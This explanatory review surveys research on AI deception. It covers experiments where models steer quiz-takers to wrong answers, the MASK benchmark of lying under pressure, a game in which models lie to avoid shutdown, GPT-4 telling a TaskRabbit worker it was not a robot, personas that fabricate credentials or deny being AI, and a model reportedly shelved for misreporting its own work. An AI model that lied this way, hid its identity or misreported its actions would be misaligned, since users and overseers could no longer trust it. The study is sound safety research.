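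In a 2023 essay quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AI systems that pass for real people "counterfeit people" and the most dangerous artifacts in human history, and argued that the law should ban their creation. In a longer passage in the blog post *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), he argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. He says counterfeit people distract and confuse citizens and exploit their fears, which lets the most powerful people, companies and governments control their attention, and that citizens may then accept their own subjugation.

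Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls Dennett's essay alarmist. Dennett's premise that machines can pass for people has held up well in text, as the San Diego experiment shows. His argument is weaker when it moves from passing for a person to controlling what people attend to. A social media feed can control attention without pretending to be anyone, and a convincing imitation of a person may have no influence on anyone's politics. Dennett's argument is stronger against concealed identity than against a human-like style, since a chatbot can be warm and informal while telling everyone that it is a machine.

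Jakesch and colleagues propose giving AI systems an "accent", a way of writing that lets people recognise them without a disclosure notice. They point out that people largely ignore such notices. Developers would reward text that people correctly recognise as a machine's, which reverses the usual training target. An accent would do little against fraudsters, who could use a model without one.

Developers' rules tend to concern what a model claims rather than how it writes. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to play characters but forbids it to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Experiments are needed to show whether models follow such rules, but a model that followed this one would score zero in AnthroDial whenever it admitted to being an AI. The rule also gives little protection to people who never think to ask.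 Even the San Diego interrogators, who knew that one witness was a machine, seldom asked directly.

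## Experiments on false beliefs about matters other than identity

Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person has a false belief about who is speaking. A fraudster or propagandist usually also needs people to believe something false about the world, for example that an investment is safe. Researchers can test whether a model causes such beliefs by asking people questions with known answers, but they also need to know how well people resist ordinary lies told by other people.

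### How well people detect lies

In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people, without training or other help, judged whether someone was lying. According to *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, these judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

The judges called 61% of truths true (hits) and 53% of lies true (false alarms). The yes/no formula then gives a d' of about 0.20 and a c of about −0.18, whereas Rathi and colleagues' interrogators had a d' of 0.81 when telling people from machines. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports that the judges called about 57% of all messages true, so they leaned towards believing what they heard. This lean lowers accuracy in a laboratory where half the statements are lies, but if only one statement in ten were a lie, someone who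 believed everything would be right 90% of the time.

Experience seems to help very little. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* gives average accuracies of 54.5% for groups such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, and 53.3% for novices. One reason may be that liars show only faint signs of lying. *Deceptively simple* describes a review of 158 possible cues to lying, in which even the cues that predicted lies, such as a higher-pitched voice, were too weak to be much use.

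People believe a stranger's lie about half the time. If they believe a model's lies equally often, the model may be no better at deceiving than an ordinary person, so a good experiment also includes human liars.

### Steering quiz-takers towards wrong answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared human persuaders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. They recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned 888 to take a quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. Of the quiz-takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude.

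The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. Some were ordinary trivia, and some paired the right answer with an invented one, such as a Munch painting called "The Ballet of the Swan". Others asked for predictions, such as whether petrol in California would be cheaper in two weeks. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz-takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its advice might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz-takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

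The researchers measured how often quiz-takers chose the answer the persuader wanted, and how often they were correct compared with people working alone:

| Measure | Claude | Human persuaders | No persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | 88.6% | 85.1% | – |
| Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it | 45.7% | 35.4% | – |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
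| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

(The first two rows don't quite match the last two because the researchers scored persuasion on the predictions against recent trends, but accuracy against what later happened.)

When arguing for the wrong answer, Claude beat the human persuaders by 10.3 percentage points (95% interval 5.9 to 14.8), or about a third of a standard deviation. It led by only 3.5 points when arguing for the right answer, and that lead was no longer significant once the researchers excluded the easiest questions.

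The 45.7% error rate overstates how often Claude deceived people, because people working alone also got 30% of the questions wrong. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. Claude's false advice lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, or about one question in seven, compared with 7.8 points for human persuaders. Claude's honest advice raised accuracy by almost as much as its false advice lowered it, so people paired with Claude averaged about 69% across both kinds of question, nearly the same as people working alone.

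The falsehoods were often specific. To convince a quiz-taker that Darwin's ship was not the Beagle, Claude wrote that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship. A human persuader claimed that Darwin had sailed on the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people, and more often used words like "absolutely" and "completely". In an exploratory analysis, these words partly accounted for Claude's advantage, although something else that accompanied them may have made its messages convincing.

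In a second study, 374 people took a quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and 185 took it alone. The quiz had questions about finance and conspiracy theories in place of the first study's predictions. DeepSeek's false advice reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%. On the question types that both studies used, DeepSeek persuaded people to choose wrong answers 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the first study's human persuaders. This comparison is weaker than the one for Claude because the second study had no human persuaders.

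### Recognised as an AI, but still believed

At the end of the quiz, the researchers asked participants whether their partner had been a person or an AI. Claude's partners recognised it as an AI 91% of the time, while the human persuaders' partners recognised them as human only 49% of the time. If these answers are treated as verdicts in a two-party test, d' is about 1.3, so participants told Claude from a person about as well as interrogators identified ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment. Claude still misled participants more often than the human persuaders did.

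Participants answered the question about identity only after ten conversations, so they may not have recognised Claude when they first took its advice. But among participants with a human persuader, those who thought it was an AI were no more or less compliant than those who thought it was human. This comparison provides no evidence that seeming human made a persuader more convincing, though it had little statistical power.

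Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After participants had seen through one of its attempts, remaining at least 80% confident in the right answer, their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount the model's arguments. If so, a deceiver that meets each victim only once would avoid this decline.

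The experiment measured choices rather than beliefs. An unsure person with only two options might follow a tip without believing it. People advised by Claude were 79% confident on average, compared with 67% for people working alone, which is some evidence that they did believe the tips. But the 79% average includes questions on which Claude was telling the truth, and the researchers did not check later whether the false beliefs had lasted.

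### False explanations for the news

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, measured belief more directly. They asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could change their rating. About half the participants rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. In each group, some saw only a verdict, such as "This is TRUE", while others also saw a reason for it. About half of the feedback was wrong.

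The researchers generated the explanations by having GPT-3 complete sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". They checked the explanations for accuracy and logic, then kept 28 headlines and 28 trivia statements, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

A wrong AI verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. All participants saw AI feedback, so the first two figures appear to compare wrong verdicts with correct ones rather than with no verdict. If so, they combine the harm of a wrong verdict with the benefit of a correct one. The explanation's added effect is easier to interpret because the software randomly assigned participants to see explanations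 or not.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the title, that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones. The claim is based on how far people moved from their first rating. Deceptive explanations moved them further, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But if someone first rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise that rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. If participants' first ratings were better than chance, deceptive explanations therefore had more room to change them. Danry and colleagues also had not planned this comparison when they registered the study.

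Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly more resistant to wrong feedback. Those who said they knew more about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe the headline when it came with a deceptive explanation. However, people were less likely to believe a false headline when the explanation, even if true, would not have shown that the headline was true. This effect was not significant for true headlines.

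### Measuring what a listener ends up believing

A speaker can mislead someone about several things over the course of a conversation, and be truthful about others. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure called belief misalignment that combines these effects. It starts with a list of facts, each true (1) or false (0), and the listener's belief about each. The listener's error is the total distance between the beliefs and the truth:

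error = Σ |truthᵢ − beliefᵢ|

belief misalignment = (error after the dialogue − error before it) / number of messages from the speaker

Suppose a seller is describing a house that has a garden but no garage and stands on a noisy street. The buyer knows none of this at first and gives each possibility a 50% chance. In two messages, the seller truthfully mentions the garden, falsely claims there is a garage, and answers a question about noise by praising the neighbourhood.

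| Claim about the house | Truth | Belief before | Belief after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a garden | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| It has a garage | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The street is quiet | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Total | | | | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The error has risen by 0.2 over two messages, so belief misalignment is 0.1. The measure picks up the evasive answer about noise, which a count of false statements would miss.

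But a true statement can also offset a lie in the score. If the seller had admitted that the street was noisy and the buyer's belief that it was quiet had fallen to 0.1, the total error would have been 1.1 and the score −0.2. The buyer would still wrongly expect a garage, which might be the only feature they cared about. A single score shows whether a conversation left someone better or worse informed overall, but not whether it contained a serious deception.

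The published scores are also harder to interpret than the formula, because Abdulhai and colleagues rescale them to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear across the full range, a listener whose total error did not change would score 0.5, not 0.

To test the measure, the researchers had 20 people rate the deceptiveness of 60 dialogues, 15 from each of four tasks: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, asking for a charitable donation and bargaining over items. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with these ratings. The next best measure, which adds up all changes in belief whether or not they bring the listener closer to the truth, reached 0.74. Counting false statements gave 0.61. With only 60 dialogues, the 95% interval for the 0.79 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the difference between the top two measures may be due to chance.

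The speakers and listeners in these dialogues were all language models. The listener was not told to be suspicious, and a model also estimated what the listener believed. The human raters judged how deceptive the dialogues looked, but nobody tried to deceive them. The correlation shows that the measure matches people's idea of deception, but it doesn't show that a person in the buyer's place would have believed the seller.

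Belief misalignment can also serve as a training target. Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to keep it low in the house-selling task. The trained model's belief misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for Meta's instruction-trained version of the model. Its task score was also lower, at 0.40 rather than 0.53, so honesty may have made it a less successful seller.

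### Finding the liar between two models

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) uses a detective game in which a human player asks two copies of GPT-4.1 up to four questions each about a crime, then decides which one to shut off. One copy must tell the truth, while the other is guilty and may lie. Both have instructions to avoid being shut off, and neither sees the other's answers.

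Visitors to an Italian science festival finished 415 games over three days and found the guilty model in 235 of them, or 56.6%. The 95% interval is about 52% to 61%, so they did slightly better than chance. Their d' was about 0.24 by the forced-choice formula, close to the 0.20 for people judging human lies. But the game had no human liars, so the results can't be used to compare GPT-4.1's skill at lying with a person's.

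The players' strategies did not help much. In nearly two-thirds of games, players asked both models much the same questions, but this did not significantly affect their accuracy. Players who accused a model directly were right 51% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't, though this difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06). Asking more questions did not clearly help either.

The guilty model answered with a question about three times as often as the honest one, and used phrases such as "perhaps" or "I don't remember" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% of the honest model's. A classifier based on four such features identified the guilty model 75.6% of the time, and simply choosing the model with shorter answers was right 60.8% of the time. As in Zhao and colleagues' study, the text contained clues that people failed to use, although in both studies the classifier had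 trained on labelled examples.

These clues may come more from the prompt than from lying itself. The guilty model was instructed to divert the conversation when the detective asked about the crucial moment, which likely led it to answer evasively and ask questions in return. Claude had no such instruction in the quiz study, and it hedged less than the human persuaders when misleading people. Teaching people to distrust a hesitant model would therefore have helped in RogueAI but could have backfired in the quiz.

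All these results come from three crime scenarios that Candussio and colleagues wrote. They also propose an extension, AutoRogueAI, in which the player helps a narrator model invent a new case and the narrator secretly decides what the guilty model will lie about. A model would then do more of the planning, but the festival trial did not include AutoRogueAI, and the researchers report no detection results for it.

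### Scoring the liar and the detective separately

A deceiver's score in RogueAI depends partly on the judge, as in the Turing test. The guilty model escaped 43% of the time against people but would have escaped 24% of the time against the classifier with the same answers.

Researchers can use social-deduction games to measure skill at deceiving separately from skill at detecting deception. In Mafia, for example, a few players secretly work together while the others try to identify them through discussion. Candussio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Costa and Vicente, *Deceive, detect, and disclose*, in which language models play a small version of Mafia. As its title indicates, the study treats deceiving and detecting as different abilities.

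A researcher would compare models as liars by having each play the mafia member against the same opponents, and as detectives by having them all face the same liars. If one model escapes in 60% of games and another in 40% against the same opponents, the first is probably the better liar. But if the first faced weaker detectives, we can learn little from the scores. The result also depends on who the opponents are. When only models play, a high deception score shows that a model can fool other models, but people may notice different things.

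### How these designs differ from identity tests

The experiments differ from the Turing test, and from one another, in what people know about possible deception, how researchers verify the false belief, and how much the model has to plan:

| Experiment | What the target knew | How researchers verified the belief | What the model had to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego identity test | One witness was a machine | They knew which witness was the machine | How to play the character it was given |
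| Quiz | The partner might be an AI and might not help | Known answers, or later events for predictions | Which false claims would support the wrong answer |
| News and trivia | The feedback came from an AI | Checks of each statement | How to finish a sentence |
| Belief misalignment | The listener was a model with no warning | A model's estimate of the listener's beliefs | What to say or leave out over several messages |
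| RogueAI | One model might lie | They knew which model was guilty | When to lie and when to be evasive |

Deceiving someone who has been warned is stronger evidence of ability than deceiving someone who trusts the source, because a warning gives people a reason to resist. Interrogators in the Turing test know what the deception will be about. The quiz-takers had a vaguer warning, and Danry and colleagues told their participants only afterwards that some of the feedback had been deceptive. The effects of a wrong verdict may therefore partly reflect people's trust in what looked like a fact-checking tool, rather than the quality of GPT-3's arguments.

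It is easier to make mistakes when verifying a belief about the world than when verifying a belief about who is speaking. One of Danry and colleagues' example statements, which they list as true, is that an aircraft's black box is black. Flight recorders are orange, so the explanation they label deceptive is correct, and a participant who believed it would have become better informed. This does not affect their main results, which concern news headlines, but such an error in the answer key can cause a true belief to be counted as evidence of deception.

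None of the tests with people required much planning. Claude had the right answer, an answer to promote and permission to lie. The guilty model in RogueAI had a motive and a ready-made account of its crime. GPT-3 needed no aim, because the researchers chose each false verdict and selected the explanations. These results are therefore evidence of an ability to deceive rather than a tendency to do so, and they don't show whether the models could devise a longer scheme. Abdulhai and colleagues gave their models more freedom. In some dialogues, the models had a goal, such as getting a buyer to visit a house, but no instruction to deceive.

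## Whether models mislead without being told to

In most of the experiments so far, the models misled people because someone had instructed them to. A test of propensity leaves that instruction out and checks whether a model misleads people anyway.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The best-known early case dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, testers from the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, gave it a task that required getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a vision impairment.

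The testers chose the goal, gave GPT-4 hints, and carried out its actions on the website, since it couldn't browse by itself. But nobody had told it to lie, and when the testers had it reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The case is therefore some evidence that GPT-4 tends to deceive, but not that it can plan and carry out a deception alone. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) mention it in *The MASK Benchmark* among several suspicious incidents, and point out that anecdotes cannot show how often models behave this way.

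### Separating lies from mistakes

MASK is an attempt to measure how often models lie under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false answer would serve some purpose. In separate conversations, they ask about the same fact neutrally and treat the model's answer as its belief. They count a lie only if the answer under pressure contradicts that belief.

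Suppose the pressure prompt asks for a press release for a politician who boasts of having nearly eliminated poverty. Four models might respond as follows:

| Model | Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 5% | Below 5% | Lie |
| B | Below 5% | Below 5% | Honest mistake |
| C | Below 5% | Above 5% | Lie, although the statement is true |
| D | Above 5% | Gives no clear figure | Evasion |

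A fact-checker who read only the press releases would treat models A and B alike. Model C resembles Sartre's prisoner, who meant to lie but accidentally told the truth. MASK also measures accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts, so B would lose points for accuracy but not for honesty.

MASK's pressure prompts are not supposed to tell the model to "lie" or "fabricate", but many come close. One of the six types asks for disinformation, and another gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user a different story. In some examples, the model is writing for an audience that the user wants to mislead, so the user would not be the one deceived. MASK therefore measures how readily a model says false things under pressure. This is closer to measuring propensity than a Turing test with a persona is, but it still doesn't measure whether models mislead people unprompted.

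### How often models lied under pressure

The researchers tested about 30 models, including the two that passed the San Diego test. The table shows a selection:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no clear belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 27.2% | 43.5% | 29.3% | 76.7% |
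| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Every model was explicitly honest in fewer than half of the examples. Repeating the same prompt made lies more likely to appear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples when each was run once, and lied at least once in 42.1% of examples when each was run ten times.

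Ren and colleagues' main honesty score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so evasions and missing beliefs raise the score. A model that refused to answer every question would get 100%. The highest-scoring model they tested was Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that could answer few of the questions correctly.

This affects the finding that models trained with more computing power were less honest (rank correlation −0.60), even though they were more accurate (+0.87). A small model can't contradict a belief it doesn't have. When the researchers excluded examples where a model had no clear belief, the correlation was weaker but still negative. When they also counted a model as honest only if it avoided lying in all ten runs, they found no correlation. The results are better evidence that scale alone does not make models honest than that it makes them less honest.

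### Does a neutral answer reveal a belief?

A model might not have beliefs at all, or its neutral answer might be just another response to a prompt. In either case, a contradiction between two answers would not be a lie.

Ren and colleagues reply that they need only a practical notion of belief, meaning an answer the model gives consistently when under no pressure. They ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. For example, if a model believes that Paris is the capital of France, it should also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. If the answers conflict, the researchers record no belief and do not count a lie. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often, which the researchers take as further evidence that it is reasonable to study beliefs in language models.

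After GPT-4o had responded to the pressure prompts, they also asked it about its response in a way meant to take it out of its role. Its admissions and denials of lying matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time.

These checks make random answers an unlikely explanation for the results, but they don't rule out a model that gives the same false answer whenever someone asks neutrally. The admissions are not independent evidence of belief, since GPT-4o could have been checking its earlier text against the facts, as it would check anyone else's. But strategic deception, in Jones and Bergen's sense, requires only falsehoods that depend on incentives or instructions, not a belief. MASK tests for this fairly directly, at least when the neutral answer is correct.

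### Newer models on the same test

Anthropic's models from 2026 score much higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card (the developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a MASK honesty rate of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports the 92% rate apparently on the same test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided lying in 73% of Ren and colleagues' examples and was explicitly honest in 48%. The newer models' rates are higher than both figures, whichever one they are closer to in what they measure.

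It is less certain how far this reflects honesty outside the test. Anthropic tested its own models, and 1,000 of the examples are public, so a model may have learned to recognise the format. A high rate may also include many evasions.

An independent project, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, tested seven newer models. Most were about as honest as the original trend would predict, or less so. Two were substantially more honest than predicted and also among the most accurate, but the project's preview does not name them. Some developers therefore seem to have found a way to improve honesty under pressure, but others apparently have not, or have not tried.

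MASK counts false statements but not omissions, so it would have missed the behavior described in *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), a blog post about Anthropic's report on that model. Testers gave the model a search tool whose results the user would not see, then planted fake results in it. In some cases the model lied by omission, specifically about Anthropic. Its answer would have misled a user who relied on it, even if every sentence was true.

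The same summary of the Mythos Preview card also reports how often models correct a false assumption in a user's question. Mythos Preview did so 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6 and 57% for Haiku 4.5. Failing to correct a user can leave them with a false belief, but the model may have missed the mistake, so these rates reflect both honesty and knowledge, which MASK tries to separate.

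### "Are you a human?"

When someone sincerely asks a model whether it is human, the right answer is always that it is an AI, so the truth is already known. The question also comes up in ordinary life. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, began with a survey of 503 people in the UK, 63% of whom said they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Most of the experiences they described involved customer service.

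The researchers then asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a human or a machine, in scenarios such as a call to a bank or a conversation on a dating site. Only 31% of the replies asked directly. Another 18% asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?"), 11% set a task such as a video call, and 3% tried a trick such as "ignore all previous instructions". The remaining 37% made no explicit attempt, although the researchers had told everyone to find out. Some of these people had misunderstood the task, and others would have looked for confirmation elsewhere or ended the conversation.

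The main test used only the direct questions. The researchers gave each model a role, such as customer service agent or companion, but no instruction about revealing its identity. Another model then classified each reply as a disclosure, an evasion or a claim to be human.

Rates of disclosure ranged from 8% to 92% among the 17 text models:

| Model | Said that it was an AI |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% |
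| GPT-5.1 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 13% |

Google's models had some of the lowest disclosure rates. The six speech models disclosed that they were AI between 10% and 57% of the time. The researchers counted evasive answers, which may still mislead, as failures to disclose, so GPT-4o's 13% does not mean that it claimed to be human in the other 87% of cases.

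Question wording explained more of the variation in the text models' replies (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI less than half the time when asked some direct questions. Models also disclosed substantially less in scam and dating scenarios than in customer service, though none of the role descriptions mentioned disclosure. This leaves people less protected in scams, where they have the most to lose from a false answer.

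A company that wants to conceal its AI can usually do so. Researchers tested three leading text models and three leading speech models. The models disclosed that they were AI 75% to 91% of the time when given no role, and 52% to 78% when given one. Adding "Never say you are AI" reduced this to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate fell from close to 90% without a role to below 5% with that instruction. This doesn't by itself show that Claude broke Anthropic's rule against denying that it is an AI, because its other replies may have been evasive rather than denials.

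Longer conversations had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose more often in one scenario and less often in another.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, argue that developers should build truthful answers to this question into the model instead of relying on a label in the app. A label can disappear when another company builds its own product on the model. But if a one-sentence instruction can suppress the built-in behaviour, it offers little protection against a company that wants to deceive its customers. It helps mainly where a company has given the model a role without thinking about disclosure.

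### Models with a profession

People may also learn that they are talking to an AI by asking how it knows something. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 openly available models this way. Diep gave each one a short persona, such as "a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience", and asked four questions in a fixed order. The first was how the model had acquired its expertise, and the last was how it knew that its explanations described what was happening in its "cognition".

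With no persona, the models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8% of their answers. With a professional persona, they did so in 36.2%, and the rate varied greatly between personas and between questions:

| Persona | First question | Fourth question | All four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial adviser | 35.4% | 80.0% | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 0.6% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 1.2% | 42.7% | 26.5% |
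| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 36.8% | 24.0% |

In about 10% of cases, a user who asked only where the expertise came from would have learned that they were talking to an AI. Some models invented a career. Llama 4 Scout, in the role of a neurosurgeon, described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3, in the role of a financial adviser, instead replied that it was not a human adviser and had learned from financial data.

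These rates overstate how often the models disclosed that they were AI. Diep used another model to classify the answers, and told it to count any reference to training data or any denial of human experience as a disclosure, even if the model otherwise stayed in character. The classifier also sometimes marked a disclosure where Diep, reading the same answer, found none, so the true rate for the neurosurgeon's first answer could be close to zero. The difference between professions may be due as much to the wording of the prompts as to the jobs, since the neurosurgeon's prompt described a distinguished career while the financial adviser's mentioned only having helped hundreds of clients.

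It is debatable whether this counts as misleading people "without being told to". The prompt didn't tell the models to hide that they were AIs, but it gave them a human biography, and nobody asked them outright whether it was true. Diep uses the term "credential fabrication" without implying an intent to deceive. He measured how readily a model includes an operator's fiction in an answer that a user might rely on. A patient who believes the claim of 25 years of experience has a false belief about the advice as well as about who is giving it.

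In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon persona and varied the instructions. With the persona alone, the models disclosed that they were AI in 22.7% of their answers. When the prompt told them to be honest if anyone asked what they really were, the rate rose to 66.6%. Most of the models could therefore have told the truth while playing the part. The instruction "Always prioritize honesty" raised the rate only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon reduced it to 12.4%. General appeals to honesty also had a limited effect in Ren and colleagues' study, where a similar instruction improved the honesty scores of two small Llama models by 12 and 9 points. A model may apply "be honest" to its medical advice but not to its invented career.

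The specific instruction did not work on every model. The disclosure rate of one Mistral model rose from 0.5% to 90%, but Google's Gemma 3 27B stayed at about 2% and Llama 4 Scout disclosed less than before.

### Why training may matter more than size

Even the smallest models in Diep's study described themselves as AIs when they had no persona. Since they could already identify themselves as AIs, a larger model's better understanding of questions may not make it disclose more reliably. The models differed in how they answered when a persona conflicted with that description. Developers influence those answers when they train a model to follow instructions, for example by rewarding it for staying in character or for correcting a user's false impression.

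Averaged across the four personas, the results fit this explanation quite well:

| Comparison | Disclosure rates |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 2.8% and 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B | 34.7% and 32.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B | 70.4% and 64.6% |
| Qwen3 235B, standard and reasoning versions | 73.0% and 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, both 671B | 74.2% and 17.6% |

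(The numbers followed by B give each model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.)

In the first three rows, models from the same developer differ several-fold in size but disclose at similar rates. In the last two rows, the disclosure rates of same-size models differ by about 50 points. The versions that disclosed less often had been trained to reason before answering, but reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because both GPT-OSS models also reason and disclosed far more often.

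Diep's statistical comparison supports the same conclusion. Accounting for a model's size improved the fit of his predictions by 0.012, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, while accounting for which model it was improved the fit by 0.380. He cautions that models differ in many ways besides size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. To isolate one, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards for disclosure.

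### When a model misreports its own work

Diep's models and those in MASK were at least given a reason to say something false. A model that gives its user a false account of what it has just done is more worrying, because the user may have no other way of finding out.

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

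Press accounts describe the problem slightly differently. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the model wasn't honest with testers about what it had and had not done to achieve its goal. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as less reliable when explaining its work, which could also cover honest mistakes. MASK separates lies from honest mistakes by comparing a model's statement with its neutral answer. A tester could similarly compare the model's report with a record of its actions and check whether its errors tended to make the work look better than it was. None of the three accounts gives a rate or describes the tests in enough detail to show whether OpenAI did this.

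Digital Trends adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, so its reports grew less reliable as its abilities improved. OpenAI intends to look for the cause. According to Engadget, it also plans to keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

Other developers' reports from 2026 are more reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, found "no new concerning alignment properties", and *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on an earlier model's report, describes an improvement in honesty. These reports are no easier to compare, because each developer chooses its own tests and decides what to call deception. A worse report may come from a worse model or a more demanding test.

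## Studies where people were not warned about AI

Interrogators in a Turing test know they may be talking to a machine, so they look for signs of one. Someone who gets a message from a stranger or reads a comment on a forum is usually thinking about what it says. If it never occurs to them that a machine might have written it, a model may need much less skill to pass as human than it would in a laboratory.

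### Why people don't think to ask

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. He set out this truth-default theory in a 2014 article, which the lawyer Richard Targow attached to *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* (2020) in a California murder case. On this theory, people accept what they are told without considering whether it might be a lie. Levine considers this habit sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and checking everything would make cooperation very slow.

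People become suspicious only when something triggers it, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts known facts, or a warning from someone else. A strong enough trigger makes them look for evidence. If they find enough, they conclude that the other person is lying. Otherwise, they eventually go back to believing that person. In an experiment by David Clare and Levine, some participants listed their thoughts about true and false statements before anyone had asked them about honesty. Fewer than 5% mentioned considering whether the speaker was honest.

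Most lie-detection experiments can't observe this default, because asking people whether someone is lying makes them suspicious. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives an example from psychology labs, where research assistants often pose as ordinary participants. The real participants almost never suspect them, so Levine puts accuracy at detecting them "near zero, not 54%". He bases this on researchers' experience rather than a measured rate, but the situation closely resembles talking to a hidden chatbot, because the deception is about who someone is.

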